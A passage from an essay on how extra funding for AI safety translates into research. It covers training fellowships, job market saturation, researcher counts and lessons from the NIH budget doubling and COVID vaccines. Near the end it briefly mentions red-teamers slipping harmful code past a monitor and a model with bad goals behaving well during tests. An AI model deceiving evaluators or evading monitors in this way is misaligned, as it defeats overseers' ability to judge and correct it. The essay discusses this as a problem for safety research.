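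So an extra $10 million could be very useful to a group with good researchers and too little computing power, and almost useless to one waiting for a clearance or a company's permission. A donor would learn little about either group from an average over both.

### Spending more doesn't reveal marginal value

Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments have grown about sixfold since 2024. If total effort grew as much and returns are logarithmic, the marginal value of effort would fall to about a sixth of its former level. Coefficient Giving still says that it keeps finding opportunities it is excited about.

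Three explanations could reconcile these. The funder may have spent too little in 2024 because it lacked staff, in which case even a sixth of the old marginal value could be above its standard. Better AI models may have made safety research more productive. Or the funder may have lowered its standard. The funder's account supports the first two explanations, and the commenter's impression of less rigorous investigations weakly supports the third. Spending would rise in all three cases, so the rise doesn't establish how steep the curve is.

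Successful grants also don't show how much the most recent funding achieved. Berger says that once his organisation's staff had found a founder and there was something to fund, many of its best grants were far better than they needed to be to win approval. Those grants would have gone ahead even if the organisation's budget had been much smaller. To learn what the latest $100 million achieved, one would have to look at the weakest projects that received money and ask what their staff would otherwise have done.

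Pay complicates the comparison further. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider higher salaries to compete for talented people. If a group pays the same ten researchers 30% more, its spending rises without adding labour. The raise may still be worthwhile if it stops three of them leaving for jobs outside safety, but a donor would have to know about those job offers to count the benefit.

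Some grants may also do harm, and a total of dollars committed counts them along with the rest. For example, one commenter on the recruitment post thought that Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight.

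## How fast training programmes and universities can add researchers

Funding can add few senior researchers within two years but many over a decade, and much of the hope for long-timeline work rests on that growth. The number added depends on how long training takes and whether graduates go on to train others.

### From first interest to independent research

Newcomers often begin with a part-time introductory course, which takes weeks or a few months. Many then apply for a fellowship, a short paid placement in which they do research under an experienced mentor. MATS, one of the largest, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. Its autumn 2026 round has an application deadline of 7 June and runs for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December (MATS, 2026). Someone who applied on the last day would wait 16 weeks to start and finish almost six months after applying.

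A fellow then usually looks for a junior research job or starts a doctorate, which takes three or four years in Britain and often five or six in the United States. Neither immediately makes someone an independent researcher. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and some thought three-month fellowships were too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. The hardest skill to teach was "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and set sensible priorities without constant guidance.

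People with relevant training can move much faster. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, began doing safety research on the side in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023 and started Apollo the same year. He had already completed a master's degree in machine learning and part of a doctorate. An undergraduate who hears about the field in 2026 might need five years or more before supervising anyone.

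A fellow who finishes in December 2026 has at most a year to contribute to work needed by the end of 2027, and will spend part of that year finding a job. If the deadline is 2035, the same fellow could be supervising junior researchers by 2031, and a few of those juniors could be supervising others before the deadline.

### How many people work in the field

McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in September 2025. About 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 in technical research. These estimates imply growth of about 40% a year overall, 26% for technical work and 71% for non-technical work.

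Some of this growth may come from better counting. McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated from their websites how many staff worked on safety. When he fitted a curve to his technical list alone, he got growth of 21% a year in staff and 24% in organisations. These rates are uncertain too. His list gives each organisation a single staff figure, and if he applied it to every year since the organisation's founding, the 21% leaves out hiring by existing organisations and is too low. He may also have missed organisations that closed years ago, which are harder to find, and that would make the 21% too high.

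If new researchers train more researchers, their number should grow exponentially, and an exponential curve fitted the number of technical staff best. A straight line fitted the number of non-technical staff well, so their growth shows less sign of compounding. The exponential fit doesn't prove that technical growth was compounding, because public interest in AI was rising quickly over the same years and could also explain it. One reader thought the technical curve was already flattening in 2025. McAleese replied that his data stopped in September, before the year's last new organisations had appeared.

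McAleese's critics mostly thought his total was too low. One academic pointed out that he had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so had missed university researchers who work on safety without using the label, as well as much of the field in China. Other errors make the total too high. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, and a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that only perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff worked on risks from transformative AI.

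AI companies are probably the largest gap in McAleese's count. He gives them 90 technical safety staff in all, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, argued that the number of people working on AI safety was alarmingly small because they might all fit on one transatlantic flight, but even that would be several times 90. In 2026, a reader of Coefficient Giving's recruitment post suggested a more recent figure of 1,400 for the whole field, which is also a rough estimate. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, now have full-time AI safety roles. It seems much more likely that this figure includes many jobs McAleese leaves out than that BlueDot has taught almost everyone he counted, which suggests that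 the true total could be twice his.

### More applicants, but no sign of weaker fellows

If training programmes were running out of good people, the fellows they admit should be getting worse. MATS asks mentors to rate their fellows out of ten and has published results for four rounds. The table combines the ratings in MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) with the application numbers in its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). The tenth round began in summer 2026, about two years after the sixth.

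| Round | Applications | Mean rating | Lower quartile | Fellows rated 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 7.20 | 6.38 | 22% |
| 7 | 878 | 7.34 | 6.50 | 33% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 7.16 | 6.56 | 25% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 7.52 | 6.75 | 40% |
| 10 | 2,210 | none yet | none yet | none yet |

The lower quartile is the most useful column for a funder, because the weakest fellows are the ones a slightly smaller programme would have turned away. It rose in every round. Applicants also became better qualified on paper. MATS's commentary describes them as less formally credentialed over time, but its own table has the share with doctorates rising from 20% in the sixth round to 28% in the ninth. (The figures for the tenth round are incomplete.)

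These ratings are weak evidence in some ways, because mentors choose their own fellows and have no common standard. MATS (2026) also found that mentors' scores on different skills mostly reflect a single overall impression. The rounds with ratings were similar in size, with 76 to 106 fellows rated in each, so a funder can learn little from them about what would happen if MATS doubled in size.

A falling acceptance rate is even less informative. If the ratings cover every fellow, MATS took about 8% of applicants in the sixth round. In the tenth it made offers to 126, or 5.7%. Places grew by about a third while applications almost doubled, so the rate would have fallen even if every new applicant had been excellent. Pivotal, a smaller research fellowship, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025 but still accepts only about 3%. People also apply to several programmes at once, so even if each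 accepts only 3%, more than 3% of applicants may find a place somewhere.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 804 of the 2,203 people in its cleaned data reached the final stage and that mentors ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 of those 189 and put the other 63 on a waiting list, so it could have expanded the round by half while taking only applicants whom mentors had ranked.

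Those 63 people may have been almost as good as the 126. Across three earlier rounds, the information in applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. MATS could calculate this only for people it had admitted, who resemble one another, so applications may predict more across the whole pool. Still, such noisy selection suggests that the next applicant in line wouldn't do much worse than the last one admitted, if someone had time to supervise them.

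### More fellows than junior jobs

The clearest signs of saturation appear when fellows look for jobs after their fellowships. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows and 300 non-research fellows in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. If the field has 1,100 people, as McAleese estimates, and grows by 21% a year, it will add about 230 jobs, or one for every ten fellows. At 40% growth it will add 440, or one for every five. There are probably fewer fellows per opening than this, because the field is larger than McAleese's count, some people complete more than one fellowship, and some fellows replace people who leave. But even if the field were twice as large and growing by 40%, there would be more than two fellows for each new job.

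*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) examined 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June and found that only 6%, about four, were open to people early in their careers. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small, covers a single day, and leaves out frontier AI companies and unadvertised jobs.

The organisations that MATS interviewed blamed a shortage of supervisors, as in the earlier example of a field with 100 seniors, though they didn't give a number for how many juniors each senior can supervise. Even organisations with money to spend therefore hire people who need little supervision. They rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, because a hiring mistake would take up time they don't have. Some larger organisations did have room for more people but couldn't get their own management to approve the posts.

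AI may make junior jobs even scarcer. People interviewed by MATS expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, as AI systems take over routine experiments and coding. Senior engineers also got more out of these tools, because they noticed when the code was badly designed. A funder who trains people now for jobs in 2030 therefore has to guess which skills employers will still want. MATS's interviews collected impressions rather than quantitative data, and when a reader asked how well its 2024 predictions had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked.

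Published employment figures look much better. In a survey of MATS alumni, between 50% and 80% or more of respondents from each round worked at AI safety organisations. People with good news are more likely to answer such surveys, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, but only those who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and it relies partly on a subjective judgement of which jobs count. If 80% of 2026's 2,300 fellows found jobs in AI safety, the field would need about 1,840 openings in a year, which is more than the total number of people McAleese counted in the field. So the leading programmes' employment rates can't be typical of all fellowships unless the field is far larger than anyone has estimated.

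The cost of adding a researcher through a fellowship depends on how many fellows stay in the field and how many of those would have joined anyway. MATS pays fellows $5,000 a month and gives them a computing budget of $8,000 a month, which comes to about $30,000 for ten weeks, not including housing, meals, travel, staff and mentors' time. If half the fellows stay in the field, that is $60,000 per person who stays. If half of those would have joined anyway, it is $120,000 per person added. That is cheap for a ten-year career, but for someone who expects AI research to be automated a year after the fellowship ends, it may be as much as hiring a researcher for that year would cost.

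### Graduates who start organisations

Fellowships can also create the jobs and mentors that the field lacks. MATS alumni founded Apollo Research, Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. In McAleese's list, the first three had about 30 staff in total, or 5% of everyone doing technical work. One alumnus said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. The founder of Timaeus thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

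Programmes' claims of this kind overlap. Pivotal lists PRISM Evals, apparently the same organisation, among those its alumni founded. Both programmes may have helped, but adding up their lists would count some organisations twice.

Compounding also requires alumni to become mentors. MATS had 446 alumni, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. If a tenth of them now mentored, they would fill about 45 of the roughly 100 mentor positions in a round, which would bring the programme much closer to sustaining itself. If only one in fifty did, they would fill about nine, and growth would depend on mentors from elsewhere. A funder would learn more about long-run returns from the share of current mentors who were once fellows than from the acceptance rate. This share would be best measured over several years, because most alumni have finished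 too recently to supervise anyone. It matters more now that MATS is moving to three rounds a year, since the same mentors may not want to take part in all three.

### The case for more capacity-building

In 2026, Coefficient Giving staff who fund field-building (which they call "capacity-building") argued that many people about to join research and policy organisations would do more good by starting or joining programmes that bring others into the field. Their basic argument was that a researcher who persuades one equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles their own impact.

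80,000 Hours makes the same case using BlueDot, whose seven staff have taught more than 7,000 people. Nearly 1,000 of those people now have AI safety jobs. If the courses made them 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot would have added the equivalent of about 100 careers, or 14 per staff member. The 10% is only an illustration. At 1%, each staff member would have added 1.4 careers, which might be no better than doing research directly.

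The main evidence that such programmes change careers is a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field. Over 60% named a specific field-building project among the most important influences on their path, most often a university group. But Coefficient Giving funds the projects it asked about, and it found some respondents through them. The survey also covered people who were already in the field or likely to enter it, so it doesn't show how many others took the same courses and lost interest. Most of the influences date from before 2023, when the field was smaller and newcomers had less competition.

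That last point matters most for diminishing returns. Persuading a friend to enter the field adds a career's worth of work only if the friend does work that nobody else would have done. If five people compete for each junior job, a sixth who gets hired mostly takes the place of one of the others. 80,000 Hours replies that the best candidate for a job is often much better than the second best, so one exceptional recruit still adds a lot. This is a good argument for seeking exceptional people, or experienced people who can create jobs, but a weak one for training more of the kind of people the field already turns away.

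Several commenters on Coefficient Giving's argument worried instead that trainees would move into capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful, and so shorten AI timelines. Someone from MATS answered that about eight of its alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. At that ratio, the programme does more good than harm unless one capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. That seems unlikely for a typical researcher, because far more people already work on capabilities and one more makes little difference.

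Average outcomes are less reassuring when a few exceptional people can have very large effects. One commenter argued that earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk helped lead to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies could outweigh everything else those efforts achieved. Others replied that anyone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it with the movement that worries about them, and that so much money now flows into AI that a few extra recruits would hardly speed it up. Another objection was that safety research may help companies sell more powerful systems. If so, an alumnus's job in safety doesn't show that their work makes anyone safer.

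A funder can use this debate without settling the historical question. For a new programme, the answer depends on where its graduates work, which the programme can track, and on what their employers reward.

### Too many researchers, too few managers and founders

A common criticism since 2025 has been that training programmes produce the wrong kind of people. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than founders and field-builders, which drives would-be founders away and slows the growth of research organisations. Its author founded an AI safety organisation, which the post acknowledges is a conflict of interest. But the estimate of 2,000 research fellows and 300 others in 2026 supports the criticism of training programmes.

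80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) identifies research managers and executives as particularly hard to find. IAPS, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship but heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run the fellowship. Most people who want to work on AI safety would rather do research than manage it. But a good research manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, and project managers and executive coaches can do the job well if they learn enough about the field.

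Some employers would still choose a researcher who can learn to manage over a professional manager who would have to learn machine learning. That may be the right choice for a team that must decide between technical projects. But much of a research manager's work is keeping projects on schedule and helping people through difficulties, and a senior researcher who hands that work to a professional manager has more time for the research judgement that nobody else can provide.

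Founding an organisation is harder to teach. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argued against loudly encouraging junior people to try it. Founders must make difficult strategic judgements without a mentor to defer to, and they often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. The commenter thought most attempts to start organisations in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, looked doomed. MATS nevertheless added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. If the track works, returns to training may fall more slowly than they would with another hundred junior researchers, because each successful founder creates jobs for several of them.

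### Universities grow more slowly

Universities are a small part of the field by McAleese's count, although they train people for longer and can offer them permanent posts, which may suit basic research. His technical list includes about 15 active university groups with around 125 full-time equivalents, a fifth of the total. The true share is probably higher, because he is more likely to have missed academics than anyone else. Hardly any of the 30 groups on his list founded since the start of 2023 are in universities, and most of the new organisations people notice are start-ups, nonprofits and government bodies.

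Universities are slow to add researchers partly because it takes years to produce a supervisor. Suppose a student begins a five-year doctorate in 2027, spends two years in a research post and becomes a professor in 2034. The first doctoral student this new professor supervises will finish in 2039. A funder who expects transformative AI by 2035 would get the first student's research by then, but almost none of the second's. Doctoral students publish before they graduate, so the long delay is in producing new supervisors. Most people with doctorates never become professors.

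Paying existing professors to move into AI safety is quicker. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, funded economists and physicists to do this. Professors already have students, and a machine-learning professor who changes topic can redirect several of them within a year. But universities can create only a limited number of posts, and a professor with a three-year grant may hesitate to take on a student for five years.

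The cost of computing is a second difficulty. A professor would need $480,000 a year to give five doctoral students the same computing budget as MATS fellows. Students who do theory or experiment on commercial models need much less.

Pay also limits how fast universities can add researchers, since no university could match the salaries that AI companies offer. If a student leaves halfway through a doctorate for a company's safety team, the field may gain a productive researcher sooner. But it loses a possible future supervisor, which matters more the later transformative AI arrives.

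Publications have grown faster than any of these inputs. By one count, new alignment preprints and posts on the online Alignment Forum rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. Most of the growth came from posts, which need no peer review. According to McAleese, the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. Some of those 300 were probably doing the same work before, since adding an interest to a profile takes only a minute. Neither figure measures how much the additional work achieved.

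### Short of people or short of problems?

If basic research has run out of problems that people know how to attack, training more researchers won't help much, however long they have. Very few people do the most theoretical work. McAleese lists eight active full-time equivalents in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act, compared with roughly 120 in interpretability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest group on his list, closed its technical side in 2024 and now appears as an advocacy organisation.

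In MATS's tenth round, 687 applicants expressed interest in the theory track and 36 of them received offers, though many had also chosen other tracks. Since so many people want to do theory and so few have jobs in it, the shortage must lie in money, mentors or promising problems. Coefficient Giving's view that ideas were not the main shortage doesn't rule out a lack of promising problems in theory, because that view concerned mainly experiments.

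The MATS interviews suggest that the shortage of research problems is partly a shortage of people who can come up with them. MATS calls researchers who carry out experiments on an existing agenda "iterators" and those who create new lines of research "connectors". Employers mostly want iterators now, but most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expect connectors to become more valuable within two years. MATS thinks that, for building the field, training connectors may already be worth more than training more iterators.

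According to MATS, most organisations have one connector, who founded them, and a staff of iterators. The 68 active technical organisations in McAleese's data average about nine full-time equivalents each, so a new connector might create useful work for eight other people. Without new connectors, additional iterators have to share the same agendas, and each adds less than the one before. The marginal value of another basic researcher would then fall quickly for people who need someone else to find them a problem, and slowly for people who can find one themselves. Fellowships can train iterators, but nobody has shown that any programme can reliably train connectors, or how many years that would take.

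## What happened when other sciences expanded quickly

AI safety hasn't been growing long enough to show what a decade of fast expansion does to a field. But several older sciences have received sudden increases in funding, and economists have studied where the money went.

### When the money goes into pay

Most research spending pays salaries. If a government doubles its research budget and the number of qualified scientists stays the same, they earn more and do about as much research as before. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used US survey data to find that federal research spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such spending produces may therefore be 30 to 50% too high.

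The best evidence that federal money caused the pay rises is that they differed between professions. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), the data ran from 1968 to 1994, when a large share of federal research money went to defence. Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. A strong economy would probably have raised pay in both groups. But a military build-up also creates jobs making weapons, which could explain part of the difference. Forbes ASAP also claims that most of the money went into higher salaries, which is more than Goolsbee's figures imply.

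How much extra work a budget buys depends on the elasticity of labour supply, ε, the percentage by which the number of workers rises when pay rises by 1%. If a budget S goes entirely on salaries, the amount of labour L it buys is proportional to:

S^(ε/(1 + ε))

With an ε of 0.5, doubling the budget buys 26% more labour. With an ε of 3, it buys 68% more. Training takes years, so ε is usually small at first and larger later, and Goolsbee accepts that higher pay can eventually draw more people into science. This is a reason to expect returns within a given year to fall more steeply for short-timeline work. Cook and Corlouer's model leaves it out, because their exponent for research spending is the same whatever the deadline. (Their 0.3 would correspond to an ε of about 0.43.)

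AI safety groups hire from two labour markets, and Goolsbee's result applies mainly to the much smaller one, experienced safety researchers. A funder spending $1 billion a year can easily bid up their pay. The other market is machine-learning engineers. Safety groups employ so few of the world's engineers that they barely affect engineers' salaries, which AI companies set. Those salaries are high, but a safety group pays about as much for its hundredth engineer as for its tenth.

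Even for a single employer, each hire may cost more than the last. Lehr (2026), in *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?*, estimates that US firms have to raise pay to attract more inventors. Suppose a safety group pays ten researchers $200,000 each and has to offer $220,000 to get an eleventh. If it then raises everyone's salary to $220,000, the eleventh hire costs it $420,000, including $200,000 in raises for the first ten.

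### Paying scientists to change topic

A funder can avoid bidding for the same specialists by persuading scientists in other fields to switch. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) estimated what this costs at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Most NIH grants go to scientists who propose their own topics, but the agency also runs competitions on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children, each with roughly $2 million to $3 million set aside. Myers compared the subject of each competition with scientists' earlier publications and studied who applied.

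Scientists required large research grants to change their work even slightly. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that a 30% change in a scientist's work, a common size in his data, costs roughly $4 million. The abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), says a one-standard-deviation change requires a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. A competition's subject also mattered far more than its budget. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to the subject had about 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

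Myers also checked whether the winners did the research that the NIH wanted. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the target subject, but both effects faded after four to five years. That wouldn't matter to a funder who expects AI research to be automated by 2028, but one who expects it in 2040 may have to pay the same professors several times to keep them from going back to their old subjects.

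These grants may be a good use of money despite high switching costs. Myers estimates that targeted competitions attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. His cost estimates are also for biomedicine, where scientists are highly specialised. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project attracted hundreds of applications with grants far below Myers's $4 million. Switching may be cheaper in AI safety, or many applicants may not have planned to switch far. For example, the economists who won money to study the control of AI will use theories they already knew. People like them can start quickly, but a funder has less say over which problems they work on.

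Changing topic also lowers the quality of the work, as measured by citations. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examined about 26 million papers, measuring how far each author had moved by comparing the journals the paper cited with those the author had cited before. Among papers by authors who had moved least, 7.4% were in the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with 2.2% among papers by those who had moved furthest. At these rates, a field needs more than three papers from the most distant newcomers to produce as many highly cited papers, on average, as one paper from researchers who moved least. The penalty also appeared in patents, and it had grown over five decades.

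Scientists might change topics because their old work was going badly, in which case the change wouldn't be the cause of their poor results. The study therefore looked at events that scientists hadn't chosen. One was the retraction of other people's papers that their work relied on, which pushed them away from a topic. Another was COVID-19, which drew researchers from many fields to one subject within months. Papers about COVID-19 received unusually many citations, but the penalty remained, as researchers whose earlier work was far from the subject did worse than those whose work was closer.

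The pandemic resembles a short AI timeline because researchers moved quickly to an urgent problem. But they still chose whether to write about COVID-19, so this evidence doesn't fully separate the effect of switching topics from the traits of the people who switch. Citations may also undervalue newcomers who are unknown in the field. For funders, this probably favors people whose previous work is close to AI safety. A machine-learning engineer who starts testing whether one model can catch another misbehaving has less to learn than a biologist would, because the engineer already reads most of the relevant papers.

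### What followed the doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government raised the NIH's budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 66% after adjusting for the rising price of biomedical research. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied the result as a warning for other sciences in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* The same two economists gave a shorter account in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

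Higher pay and prices seem to have absorbed little of the money. The two figures imply that research prices rose by 15 to 20% over the five years, while consumer prices rose by about 13%. This effect is much smaller than Goolsbee's study might suggest, and immigration may be the reason. The number of postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary posts) grew quickly during the doubling, and grew most among those born overseas. Many defence employers can hire only US citizens, so they couldn't draw on foreign scientists in the same way.

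Scientists responded to the money by applying for more grants. *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (The Finch and Pea, 2012) reprints figures for the R01, the grant that usually lets a scientist run an independent laboratory. Applications rose from about 24,200 in 1998 to 29,600 in 2003. Universities borrowed to expand and hired more staff, many in posts that lasted only as long as the grants that funded them. Average R01 budgets also rose, from $247,000 a year in 1998 to $388,000 in 2009.

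After the increases stopped, the budget fell, and by 2007 it was 10.9% below its 2004 peak in real terms. The NIH cut the number of new awards by 20% from 2003 to 2006. Scientists who feared losing their laboratories submitted more proposals, so a smaller share could succeed. By 2007, successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award. The R01 success rate fell from over 30% when the doubling began to 20% by 2006, and had recovered only to 22.2% by 2009. Issues in Science and Technology reports a steady rate of about 25% during the doubling, perhaps because it counts different grants, but also a large drop afterwards.

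By the same article's figures, the budget rose 66% and then fell 10.9%, which left it about 48% above its 1998 level. This is inconsistent with the article's claim that the cuts largely undid the doubling. Biomedical science was in crisis despite having far more money than before the boom, because it had trained people and built laboratories on the assumption that the budget would keep rising.

Suppose a field has 1,000 posts, 50 people leave each year, and growing budgets add 200 posts a year. Newcomers have 250 openings a year. If the budget stops growing, nobody loses a post, but openings fall to 50 a year. Students who entered while budgets were growing then compete for a fifth as many openings, and training programmes keep producing graduates for several years after that growth ends.

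Young scientists suffered most. Many had trained during the boom and were looking for independent posts just as these became scarcer. By 2005, the average age of first-time R01 recipients had risen to 42.9, from 37.3 in the mid-1980s, and the share of grants going to people aged 35 or under had fallen to 3%, from 22% in 1980. The doubling didn't cause these trends, which began long before 1998, but it didn't reverse them either. Its supporters had hoped it would help more young scientists start laboratories. Ten years after the doubling ended, according to Pacific Standard's *How We’re Unintentionally Defunding the National Institutes of Health*, the share of laboratories run by young scientists had fallen to nearly half its 1998 level.

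The extra money's effect on research is harder to judge. The number of biomedical papers from US laboratories kept rising at about its old pace, and biology and medicine didn't increase their share of all US science papers between 1995 and 2005. The comparison with other sciences is useful because the NIH has no direct control group. But a laboratory that opened in 2002 might publish its best work in 2010, and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality. The evidence for a career crisis is much stronger than the evidence that the money achieved little.

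Freeman and Van Reenen recommend slower and steadier growth because expanding quickly costs disproportionately more. Many economic models assume that the yearly cost of expansion rises with the square of its speed. Growing by an amount G over T years then costs:

T × (G/T)² = G²/T

By this formula, disruption costs five times as much when a field expands in two years as when it grows by the same amount in ten. Someone sure of automation by the end of 2027 might accept that cost, partly because any slump would come after that date. If automation took longer, the field would face the slump with many more trainees than jobs. AI safety already trains more fellows than it has openings for, even while its funding is growing quickly. A funder who thinks a wide range of timelines is plausible could set some money aside to support people through a slowdown, as Freeman and Van Reenen suggest universities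 do.

### Falling output per researcher

Long-timeline work depends on what researchers can still achieve after a field has been growing for decades. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity as growth per researcher and finds that it has fallen across industries, products and firms. Sustaining the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which means output per researcher fell by roughly 7% a year over about four decades.

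Whether output has fallen depends on how one measures it. A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the choice of proportional growth as the benchmark. Each doubling of chip density adds twice as many components as the doubling before, so output per researcher has risen sharply if one counts components. In AI safety, the proportional measure could even overstate later progress. Suppose it takes ever more researchers to halve the risk of catastrophe, first from 20% to 10% and then from 10% to 5%. The second halving is the same proportional reduction but prevents only half as much expected harm.

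*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) raises a more serious objection. The number of US researchers rose more than sixfold from 1960 to 2017 while economy-wide productivity growth stayed roughly constant, so growth per researcher fell to about a sixth. But a profession that expands this much may have to recruit less able people. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by about 60%. If so, six times as many researchers supplied only about 2.4 times as much research ability, and growth per unit of ability fell to about 40% of its old level. Weaker recruits would then account for roughly half of the total decline in proportional terms.

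Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings, although pay is an imperfect guide to how good someone is at research. People who left research for other graduate jobs earned less than researchers who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving were less able than average. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a Danish study in which the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when the government expanded doctoral places. They attribute most of the fall in researchers' average ability to the growth of college education. Their detailed US survey begins only in 1992, so their estimate for earlier decades depends more on assumptions about how ability is distributed.

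A decline in research productivity caused by weaker recruits stops once research no longer takes a growing share of the workforce, whereas a decline caused by good ideas running out continues. AI safety has perhaps one or two thousand people, so it could grow tenfold without using up much of the world's scientific talent. The field might run short of able people who care about the problem, but MATS's ratings of its fellows show no sign of that so far.

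The decline that Bloom and colleagues measured in the chip industry is also fairly slow, so over two years it matters less than the limits on expanding a field that quickly. At 7% a year, output per researcher falls by 13% in two years and 52% in ten. A small field that multiplies its workforce may use up its easy problems faster than the chip industry did, or more slowly if it keeps finding new ones.

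### How vaccine makers used billions in less than a year

COVID-19 vaccines are the best counterexample to the claim that extra money achieves little when the deadline is short. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Moderna's first volunteer received an injection in March, and by December Britain and the United States had authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. The fastest vaccine before that, for mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years. The US government's Operation Warp Speed committed more than $10 billion during 2020.

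Much of this money paid for manufacturing and doses. For Moderna's vaccine, the US government initially committed roughly $1 billion for development and $1.5 billion for the first 100 million doses. So the case shows that a whole industry can absorb billions quickly, but it is weaker evidence on whether its scientists could.

Decades of earlier research had made the science unusually ready. By 2005 researchers knew how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule in both vaccines that carries instructions to cells, to reduce the unwanted immune reaction it provoked. By 2017 others had found how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that a vaccine needs. Without such a head start, governments and companies had spent billions of dollars over more than 30 years on an HIV vaccine and still didn't have one by 2020. Long-timeline research of this kind competes with short-timeline spending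 for money, but it can also raise the amount that a field can use well in an emergency.

Existing firms then did most of the work on vaccines. Pfizer already had factories, trial managers and staff who knew what regulators would ask for, so it didn't need to train a new generation of vaccine researchers. AI companies have some of the same advantages, as Anthropic's reassignment of product engineers to security suggests. But a government could pay Pfizer for doses, and there is no standard product it could order from AI companies to make their systems safe.

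Money also saved time by letting companies overlap steps they would usually take in order. A company normally waits for trial results before it manufactures millions of doses, because the doses are worthless if the vaccine fails. Governments took on much of that risk, so companies could start production while the trials were running. Even with this funding, the trials could not show whether a vaccine worked until enough volunteers had caught the disease.

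AI safety has both kinds of serial dependency. A funder can pay for computing time, staff and a follow-up study before the first experiment has finished, accepting that some of the money will be wasted. But paying in advance won't help if researchers need the first result to decide what the second experiment should be. Ord's concern about serial depth is mostly about this second kind, which seems more common in basic research than in strengthening a company's security.

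Above all, vaccine makers had a clear test of success. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had more than 43,000 participants. In its main analysis, 162 people in the placebo group caught COVID-19, compared with eight in the vaccine group, so the vaccine was about 95% effective. Operation Warp Speed could therefore back six vaccines based on three technologies and use trials to find out which ones worked.

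A test like this greatly reduces the waste in funding several approaches at once. Suppose each of six independent projects has a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, and even the sixth project adds five percentage points. But if people can use only one project and nobody can tell which has succeeded, they have to pick at random. Their chance of picking one that works is still 30%, so the other five projects add nothing.

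Most AI safety research lies between these extremes. Researchers can try to break into a computer system or slip harmful code past a monitor, and count how often they succeed. For these problems, a funder can pay several teams and keep the best result. It is much harder to test whether a training method has given a model good goals, because a model with bad goals might behave well during the test. Six rival training methods could all pass on today's models and fail on a more capable one, so a funder could not use the test to choose between them.

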